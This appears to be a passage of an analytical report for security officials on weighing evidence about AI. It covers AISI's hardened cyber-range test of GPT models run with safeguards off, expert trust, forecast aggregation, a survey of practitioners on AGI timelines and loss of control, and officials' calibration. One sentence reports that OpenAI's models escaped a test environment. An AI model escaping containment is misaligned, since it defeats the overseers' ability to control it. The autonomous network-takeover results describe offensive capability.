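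Other agencies can tell an official what attackers are doing, which no laboratory test can show. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency had seen AI make old kinds of attack faster and cheaper, but an official who heard only about the rise might think that AI was inventing new ones.

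Reports of AI-enabled attacks depend on victims coming forward and on someone recognising that the attacker used AI. Agencies also compete for money and influence, which may lead those that defend networks to emphasise the threat and those that break into foreign networks to emphasise the opportunities.

The press is faster than any of these and reaches everyone, including the official's boss. Journalists can draw on several sources and ask awkward questions, but they have to leave out detail, and a busy official may read only the headline.

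Finally, officials use AI themselves. This is a fair test in a subject they know, as when a former artillery officer judges an answer about artillery, but it is a poor guide to a frontier model's hacking skill. The chatbot on the officer's phone may be an older or cheaper model, and has safeguards that government testers switch off. One brilliant answer or silly mistake is also too little evidence to judge a model by.

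### What AISI's hardest test showed

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, was the model in the headlines at the start of December 2026. AISI had tested both models, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, on Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest so far. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its defences. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path that the designers had left for models to find.

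The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no further guidance. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
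| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

An official who turns these counts into a capability claim has to include the test conditions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the claim is roughly that in November 2026, with its safeguards off and no security team opposing it, the model took control of the research part of a small, hardened, simulated network in all 12 completed attempts. The model might still fail sometimes, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row. The count also excludes any runs that stopped early.

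The five hours in Constantin's headline comes from a single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Constantin explains further down that the safeguards were off and that AISI had made a configuration mistake. An official who read only the headline would probably conclude that AI can now break into any well-protected organisation in five hours.

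The test does not support that, partly because the network had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI systems to respond to an intrusion (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed if somebody is watching. A ministry with a round-the-clock security team might have cut the intruder off or missed the signs, and the test does not show which. A hospital with nobody on duty at night is much closer to the test conditions.

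The configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The result therefore shows what a model can do once it has a good foothold, but not whether it could have gained that foothold by itself. However, the mistake cannot have made the rest easy, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network.

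Zorz lists further caveats from AISI's technical report. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. Some differences probably made the test harder than real life, since the fictional company had no staff to trick and no forgotten old equipment. AISI thought the models might do better with improved supporting software, more money to spend or a person steering them. AISI also did not test human hackers working with a model, who matter more to an armed force than a model working alone.

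An official who knows all this should still be more worried than she was in April, when AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. Hardening a network is one of the main things defenders do, and here it was not enough. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that results without safeguards do not reflect public deployment. And since AISI tested only OpenAI's models, the result is not direct evidence of what China has.

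### Goldman's two experts

No test can settle most of what officials want to know, so on those questions they have to decide which experts to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two contradict each other and she has no opinion of her own worth relying on. He thought another philosopher, John Hardwig, was too pessimistic in calling such trust blind. Goldman argued that she can have her own reasons for thinking one expert has better grounds for a conclusion, even if she does not share those grounds. He listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

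Goldman doubted that laypeople can often judge a technical argument directly, but thought they can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to. That is some evidence that the first expert knows more. He warned that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

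AI companies can afford to send good speakers, so officials risk being swayed by how well a claim is presented. They can reduce this risk by having the two sides answer each other in writing, and by giving credit to people who raise objections to their own work, as AISI did when it pointed out the missing defenders.

An official who has read some history may be able to judge arguments about AI's distant future nearly as well as an engineer can. Fisher and Severini accept that many questions about AI's development are highly technical, such as whether current methods will keep improving with more computing power. But they argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends more on beliefs about history and technological change. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed his own fears partly to being "mildly depressed".

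When one expert makes a claim, another expert's agreement is further evidence for it only if she would have had some chance of noticing a mistake, perhaps because she ran her own experiment or checked the first expert's reasoning for errors. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

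AI experts' opinions are only partly independent, because they read the same company reports and each other's drafts. For example, Mitre works at RAND, Danzig sits on its board, and Sarma and colleagues thank both men for feedback on their report. Asking for feedback is ordinary good practice, and these links don't make any of them wrong, but an official should count Mitre's testimony, Danzig's interview and the report as somewhat fewer than three separate opinions.

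It is hard to say how many fewer. Levy points out that scientists rightly depend on one another all the time, and that telling healthy dependence from groupthink takes expertise in the field.

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement among experts, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what the field considers basic. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone understands how models work, but not that they can forecast or know anything about warships. A security clearance shows only that the government trusts them with secrets. The most informative credential is often a senior job at a frontier AI company, which also creates a conflict of interest.

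Goldman thinks that for a layperson with nothing else to go on, evidence of bias in only one of two experts is reason enough to prefer the other. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap could have arisen without anyone lying, since companies may have studied their more promising drugs.

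That advice is hard to follow with AI, because the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that will sell it. An official who ignores them can only consult people who have never used it. It is also not always clear whether a claim serves the company's interests. Calling a model "better aligned" can only help sales, but calling it dangerously good at hacking advertises its power and also invites restrictions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it put the model in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, which an official could have read as either an admission of danger or advertising. AISI's finding that the test results supported the rating was therefore useful.

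Independent critics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which is hard for an outsider to detect. Critics may now also depend on the companies' own models. Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their RAND report on AGI forecasts, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised the text. It is hard to know whether this affected their conclusions. They recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for continuous testing outside the companies.

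Goldman thought an expert's **track record** might be the best evidence a layperson can get. He noticed that she can check some claims without understanding the subject, because a statement that only an expert can judge today may be obvious later. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see.

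Officials can eventually check many predictions about AI without technical expertise. In April, only specialists could judge whether a model would take over a hardened network by the end of 2026, but by December an official could look up the answer. De Zoete admitted that AISI's own expectation had been too conservative. An official's staff could keep a list of such predictions, with names and dates, and consult it before the next briefing. The list would help less with AGI, because the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging anyone's record, as Sarma and colleagues found. Someone who is good at predicting the next six months may also be bad at predicting the next ten years, and among a hundred forecasters, a few will have excellent records through luck.

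Levy accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant but doubts that they can help someone who truly doesn't know whom to believe. He thinks people can use them only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts by trusting the wrong people will go further wrong. His argument is persuasive for a private citizen with a search engine, but a minister can also commission a test, hire specialists or make access to the model a condition of a contract. She still has to choose the testers, though, and that choice depends on whom she already trusts.

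### Two experts, two forecasts

Sometimes an official does all this and still has two credible experts who disagree. One gives a 1% chance that AI will enable an attack that blacks out a large city within a year, and the other gives 75%. Her staff want a single number, and the plain average is 38%.

A common alternative is to average the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 1% becomes 1/99 and 75% becomes 3. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

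√(1/99 × 3) ≈ 0.174

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here gives 0.174/1.174, or about 15%. If the ministry would buy emergency generators at any risk above 25%, the choice of method determines whether it does.

The two methods differ most when somebody gives an extreme answer. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), which calls the second method logarithmic pooling, gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%, which pool to about 3%, whereas the plain average is 25%. An expert who says 0.1% is claiming to have very strong evidence. Using the geometric mean amounts to accepting that claim, which helps if she has the evidence but hurts if she is merely overconfident. If the expert who said 1% had said 0.01% instead, the plain average would barely have moved, but the geometric mean would have fallen from 15% to about 2%.

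The plain average is right if the official thinks one expert has the correct figure and the other is wrong, but she cannot tell which. Each expert then has a 50% chance of being right, and half of 1% plus half of 75% is 38%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method with a similar case, in which a layperson hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The geometric mean makes more sense if the official thinks both experts are weighing real evidence and each is somewhat off.

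*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) argues that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on how the experts reached them. If two experts both say 75% after reading the same report, the combined forecast should be 75%, which is what the geometric mean gives. If they started from even odds and found separate evidence, the official should multiply their odds of 3 to 1, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. She therefore needs to ask what the experts have read before her staff combine their forecasts.

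The official also needs to ask whether the experts are answering the same question. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The average of those dates would not answer either question. Differing definitions do not explain every disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In that case the official is probably better off taking both estimates to the meeting, along with the reason they differ.

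### Five briefings, one demonstration

An official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can take over a defended network. Over two weeks, she hears five briefings that say it can. She judges that she would be three times as likely to hear each one if the claim were true as if it were false.

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) sets out. Her starting odds are 1/9. The first briefing triples them to 1/3, a probability of 25%, and the next four raise it to 50%, 75%, 90% and about 96%. If the briefings really were independent, she is right to be nearly certain.

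But suppose all five briefers had watched the same company demonstration, or had heard about it from someone who had. Then she has one piece of evidence and should have stopped at 25%. Goldman proved the general point that, after the first briefing, the second should raise her confidence only if it is more likely to be given when the claim is true than when it is false. A briefer who passes on whatever he saw at the demonstration would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so the likelihood ratio is one and her odds don't change.

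By the evening of 2 December 2026 an official could easily have read about the Zero Energy result in five places: AISI's report, de Zoete's post on X, Constantin's article, Zorz's article, and the NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two government bodies and two news outlets would have told her much the same thing, but they all relied on one set of test runs. The NCSC had even helped to review the network.

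Giving the retellings no weight would be too strict. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A second-hand endorsement can be informative. For example, the NCSC employs people who could have spotted a serious flaw in the test, and it might not have repeated the claim if they had. If each of the four retellings were 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the official in the example would put the claim's probability at about 41%, well above 25% but far below 96%.

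She needs evidence from a different source to get much further. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a partial example, because they used different challenges and testers, though OpenAI helped arrange the tests.

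## What 111 US national security practitioners said in 2026

The fullest public evidence about what American security officials believe comes from a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published in September 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 people more than 70 questions, on subjects from the arrival of AGI to nuclear weapons. The results need careful reading, partly because IST's own staff have misstated some of them.

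### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and earlier participants' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, 16 of them in an interview and the rest online. IST offered each of them $150 for an expected 30 to 50 minutes of work. The survey opened about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

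Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years, and one had served for 42. Among those with government service, 47% had worked in the defence department, 33% in the president's executive office, which includes the National Security Council staff, and 21% in the intelligence agencies. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, as saying that her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach. That difficulty makes even an imperfect survey of their opinions useful.

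They were also unusually interested in AI. Some 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. More named technology or technology policy as a main field (55%) than defence (35%) or intelligence (16%). The 21% from the intelligence agencies was only about 20 people. IST's figures also combine serving and former officials, so they don't show what serving officials alone think.

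This is a convenience sample, meaning that IST chose people it could reach rather than drawing them at random from all US security officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue. The funder, the Future of Life Institute, may have made this worse. It campaigns on AI risk, and its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. That same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) publicly named the funder and listed "helping to prevent the unthinkable" as one aim. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. But naming a funder can still affect who takes part, since an official who thinks AGI is hype has little reason to spend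 50 minutes answering questions about it for people who fear it.

In their foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not lean too far either way. But sample size does not prevent this, because another thousand people reached through the same contacts would probably have leaned the same way as the first 111.

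The answers may not even represent the people whom IST invited. Among respondents, 87% (about 97 people) put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. Depending on how the 239 people who did not take part would have answered, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28% to 96%. Both extremes are implausible because they require all 239 to fall on the same side of the 10% threshold, but the survey data are not enough to narrow the range.

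### When AGI and ASI might arrive

The median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median date for the move from AGI to ASI was 2038, typically about five years after the respondent's own date for AGI. Twenty people said that move would never happen. If IST's median leaves them out, the median for the whole group is later than 2038.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that the median respondent was 90% confident of seeing AGI by 2040.

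Some respondents also struggled to express their beliefs as probabilities. IST asked for the dates by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the event. These dates have to run in order, because someone who is 90% sure of AGI by 2035 must be at least that sure of it by 2040. Seventeen people gave dates out of order, and IST kept only their 50% dates. Two more gave the dates exactly backwards, and IST reversed them. So about one respondent in six gave a forecast that was inconsistent as written. Their best guesses may still be useful, but these errors are a reason not to put much weight on the difference between, for example, 2032 and 2034.

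The respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident, 39% sceptical and only 5% very confident. An official who expects clear warning can delay expensive preparations until it comes, but one who expects none has to pay for them based on a forecast. Several respondents thought a warning might not help much anyway, because the government has no agreed process for deciding how to respond to one.

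### A median that few people held

IST asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the answers clustered at both ends and not around the middle. At least a quarter of respondents said 15% or less, and at least a quarter said 75% or more. Hardly anyone seems to have held the view the median suggests, that loss of control is unlikely but far from remote.

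Ten invented answers show how this can happen:

5%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 46%, 70%, 75%, 80%, 90%

The median is 33%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers (20% and 46%), but nobody gave an answer close to that. Five people consider loss of control fairly unlikely, and four consider it much more likely than not. The mean, about 43%, summarises their views no better.

If a minister's staff tell her that "experts put it at one in three", she will imagine a cautious consensus and may choose a moderate policy that neither group of experts would recommend. She would learn more from hearing that the experts fall into two groups and asking each what it expects to happen.

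She might find that they had different events in mind. According to the press release, IST asked about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". That could describe a model that copies itself across the internet and resists every attempt to shut it down, or a government that has handed so many decisions to AI that it can no longer take them back. Of the respondents, 39% named people gradually ceding agency to AI as one of the top three threats to US security. Someone thinking of the second case could easily say 75% without expecting anything dramatic.

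The answers about catastrophe partly support this explanation. While 87% of respondents put the chance of losing control within ten years at 10% or more, only 26% gave a figure that high for an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten put loss of control at 10% or more but catastrophe below 10%, even though the second question allowed more time. They may believe that humans could live with AI they did not control, or they may have ignored the words "no way to regain it". A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

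The 33% figure has already been misreported. It is a probability, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release presented it as the share of respondents who expected loss of control within ten years. Mauro records that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although at least half of them thought it less likely than not. A journalist, DiMolfetta (2026), chose a headline that the data do support, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*.

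### The 61% headline

IST has most emphasized the finding that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This figure combines answers to two questions. The first asked how likely AI was to cause the catastrophe just described, and 40% said at least 5%. The second asked for the highest risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to gain the economic and strategic advantages of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

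Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. The percentages that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report for them work out as follows:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both | 55 | n/a | 50% |

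The 61% is 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Answers from the 55 who did not respond to this question might have raised or lowered the share.

Even the 34 include some doubtful cases, because respondents picked ranges rather than exact figures. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and would accept 4% chooses "1% to under 5%" both times, so IST counts him as "at or above" his limit although he is below it. The true share of the 56 who were at or above their limits is between 45% and 61%.

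If the 56 had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 56) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. A result of 61% would then be compatible with a true figure of 48%, so it could not reliably establish a majority. With a convenience sample the uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the figure correctly in their executive summary, as 61% "of those who answered both questions". Shanahan and Reiner omit that condition in the foreword and refer to a majority of respondents. According to a heading in the appendix, most experts place the risk above their limit, which is untrue even of the 56.

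Someone whose estimate exceeds her limit may not want to stop, because the first question covers catastrophes caused by anybody's AI, while the second concerns the risk worth running for AI leadership. Suppose an official puts the total risk at 6% and her limit at 3%, but thinks that most of the danger would remain if the United States dropped out, because China would continue. She may still want her country to race. An action threshold also has to include the downsides of acting, which a stated limit leaves out.

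On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose a balance, 32% preferred safety and 29% preferred speed. The gap between safety and speed amounts to about three people, though Shanahan and Reiner call it a tilt towards caution. Respondents with strong preferences favoured safety more clearly, with 12% strongly prioritising safety and only 2% strongly prioritising speed. The title of the press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, echoes one respondent's written prediction about what the government would do.

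The respondents agreed much more about particular uses of AI than about odds or limits. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% would forbid AI from controlling nuclear command systems autonomously. A smaller majority, 56%, supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorisation. Only 10% would prioritise developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

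### What AI can do now, and whether armed forces can use it

IST wanted to learn what practitioners think AI can do, but it asked them mostly about threats, forecasts and policies. Shanahan and Reiner concede that every finding "assumes" AI has the potential to be extraordinarily powerful, so the survey is a poor way to measure doubt about that potential.

The survey came closest to measuring beliefs about AI capabilities in an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered, mostly specialists. The questions were about AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Of these respondents, 92% said agents could already discover software flaws by themselves, and 82% said agents could match human experts on specific tasks. These beliefs fit the public evidence at the time, such as the AI Security Institute's finding in April that Mythos Preview could take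 over a small simulated network without help.

The same specialists were less sure what would follow. Although 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defence, 57% expected it to favour attackers in the near term. Both can be true if attackers benefit sooner. Several respondents thought that attackers would mostly use AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, and that small operators of water and rural power systems would suffer most. When asked whether operators could regain control of an agent that went beyond its task, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and nobody was highly confident.

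Only 25 people answered another optional section, on chemical and biological weapons. About 70% of those who answered the relevant question said that AI already made biological weapons easier to develop, or would within three years. In their written answers, they broadly agreed that AI can design pathogens but disagreed about how much this matters in practice. One called design "not nearly as important as the ability to actually grow pathogens" and spread them.

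A similar gap appears in the answers to the questions about the US armed forces, which were open to all respondents. 73% counted cyber defence among AI's most significant opportunities for the military, and 61% counted intelligence analysis. But respondents saw people, data and procurement as the main obstacles. One thought success would depend most on a workforce that understands AI, while another thought talent mattered less than getting separate databases to work together. In roughly a quarter of the answers about obstacles, respondents blamed slow procurement. One respondent expected the military that learns fastest to win "even if the AI itself is slightly worse", which is close to Danzig's view.

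These are informed opinions about integration, which IST did not check against any fielded system. They are still more useful than the predicted dates for AGI to an official with a budget to spend, because former defence officials have seen procurement fail many times and have no comparable experience to draw on when predicting AGI.

### What they said about their colleagues

IST also asked respondents to name the most significant gap in the US national security community's understanding of AI. The question presupposes a gap and encourages people to describe others' misunderstandings, as most respondents did. They often said that their colleagues underestimate how fast AI is improving, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

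Others thought that the community overestimates AI, or both overestimates and underestimates it. One complained that AI companies keep promising that everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in security settings. The same official can underestimate how well next year's model will score on a test and overestimate how well this year's will run on a classified network. But respondents also contradicted each other. One said that leaders had focused so much on risk that it held back innovation, and another said that AI was becoming more dangerous sooner than people expected.

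Many answers concerned dependence on vendors. Respondents said the government cannot check systems for itself because it has too few people with the right technical skills and spends too little on test and evaluation. Some feared that companies could use this to shape policy in their own favour, and others objected to their prices. If the respondents are right, their own forecasts have the same problem, since those who predicted AGI by 2032 had to rely on many of the same companies for evidence.

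IST found that a number of experienced people believe the government cannot verify what AI companies claim about their products. Cybersecurity Dive reported this as a key finding, as though IST had established that the belief was true. These people are well placed to know, although some of them also work in AI policy and would gain influence if others agreed. The belief is also common outside their circle. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all the experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

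A minority rejected AGI as a useful way to think about AI. Some suspected companies of bending the definition and argued that the government can improve its use of AI without predicting when AGI will arrive. That argument is reasonable for most purchases but weaker for decisions that take ten years to produce results. Their objection also makes the 2032 median slightly less reliable, since some people may have given dates for something they consider badly defined.

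IST seldom says how many people made a given point. Its staff used language models to help find themes in more than 1,000 written answers and then read the full text themselves, but they mostly report that "several" or "many" respondents said something. The claim that the community both over- and underestimates AI could come from five people or fifty. Nearly everyone in the sample already worked on AI policy, so the survey included few of the colleagues they were describing. A survey of generals and agency heads with no special interest in AI might find that they are as complacent as the respondents say, or that they have heard the warnings and disagree.

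### How AI researchers and forecasters compare

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' AGI dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, but the Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI, a lower standard than human-level ability in every domain. Other groups give dates more than a decade later:

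| Group | When asked | Even odds of AGI or something similar |
|---|---|---|
| IST respondents | April–July 2026 | 2032 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | 2033 |
| Superforecasters on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Experts on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |

The Metaculus date comes from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which warns that definitions vary. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its results for AGI. Panellists had to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. IST's definition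 required only human-level knowledge and intelligence, but in all domains.

The LEAP dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Including the other 20% would move the experts' even-odds date to roughly the late 2050s. The difference in definitions might explain several years of the gap with IST's respondents, but probably not 25. The Forecasting Research Institute worked on both surveys, which ran at the same time for nearly two weeks. Asking the same question in both would have shown how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

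The researchers' estimate of 2047 is the oldest. Sarma and colleagues report that it was 2060 in the previous year's survey, so it came 13 years closer in a single year. The same researchers might not still say 2047 after the models of 2026.

The practitioners look no more alarmed about catastrophe than the experts, and possibly less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what LEAP panellists said in May and June, while IST's survey was still open. They considered a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people, about 80 times IST's threshold. The median expert gave it a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and 1% if it progresses slowly. The typical IST respondent expected fast progress and gave a figure somewhere near 5% for IST's smaller disaster, which ought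 to be more likely.

AI researchers also gave higher figures than IST respondents for the very worst outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in their 2023 survey, the median estimate for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most IST respondents put extinction below 1%. The difference is partly due to the questions, since IST asked about extinction alone, set a limit of 50 years and offered a choice of ranges. Still, the low IST estimates suggest that the Future of Life Institute's name did not fill the sample with people expecting doom.

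Recruitment can certainly have that effect. In the same study of a public event, the audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the talks began. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording and date differed slightly, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are already worried about it.

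*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were also divided on the risks, the timing and whether AI that improves itself would set off runaway progress. The two camps in the IST survey may have got their disagreement from the experts they read.

A group inclined to worry about AI can still forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* studied a self-selected group of forecasters who resembled junior AI professionals. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts of 2025 scores on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, although next year's test scores are much easier to predict than the arrival of AGI.

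## How accurate officials' confidence is

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of most probabilities that officials give about AI, because they concern events that are years away. Researchers have instead tested security officials on questions with known answers and checked which forecasts in old intelligence reports came true.

### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. An official who gives a 90% chance to each of 100 statements is perfectly calibrated at that level if 90 of them are true, and overconfident if only 57 are. A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated official would be wrong about one in ten of these statements.

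The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Each true statement costs the overconfident official (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each false one costs her (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. With 57 true and 43 false, her average is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354

If she had said 57% every time, she would have scored about 0.245, slightly better than the 0.250 that someone who knows nothing would get by answering 50% to everything. Because she overstated what she knew, she scored much worse than 0.250. Anyone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to score better than someone who always says 50%.

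To be useful, forecasters need discrimination as well as good calibration. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to statements that turn out to be true than to those that turn out to be false. If 57 of 100 statements were true, an official who gave each one 57% would be perfectly calibrated, but she could not tell anyone which to believe. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

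### Friedman's 1,894 officials

The 90% and 57% in this example are real results from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), which analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials took Friedman's surveys between 2015 and 2023 while studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. About 73% were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. Friedman largely avoided the self-selection that weakens the IST survey, because colonels normally have to study at such a college and more than 90% of students in most classes took part.

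Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, giving the chance that each was true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250, the score for answering 50% every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but 96% of them would have scored better if they had made all their judgements less certain.

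Members of the public who took one of the surveys did about as badly. Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study:

| Stated probability | True for officials | True for Mechanical Turk respondents | True for Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
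| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The Good Judgment volunteers answered different questions and had time to look things up, so the comparison is biased in their favour. Friedman has found similar overconfidence in students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

The officials also leaned towards believing false statements. Their estimates were off by 33 percentage points when they said 90%, but by only 22 points when they said 10%. To check that his wording had not caused this, Friedman gave random halves of some classes opposite versions of a question. For example, one half estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two halves' average estimates should add up to 100%.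 Across 280 questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, or that they tend to agree with statements put to them.

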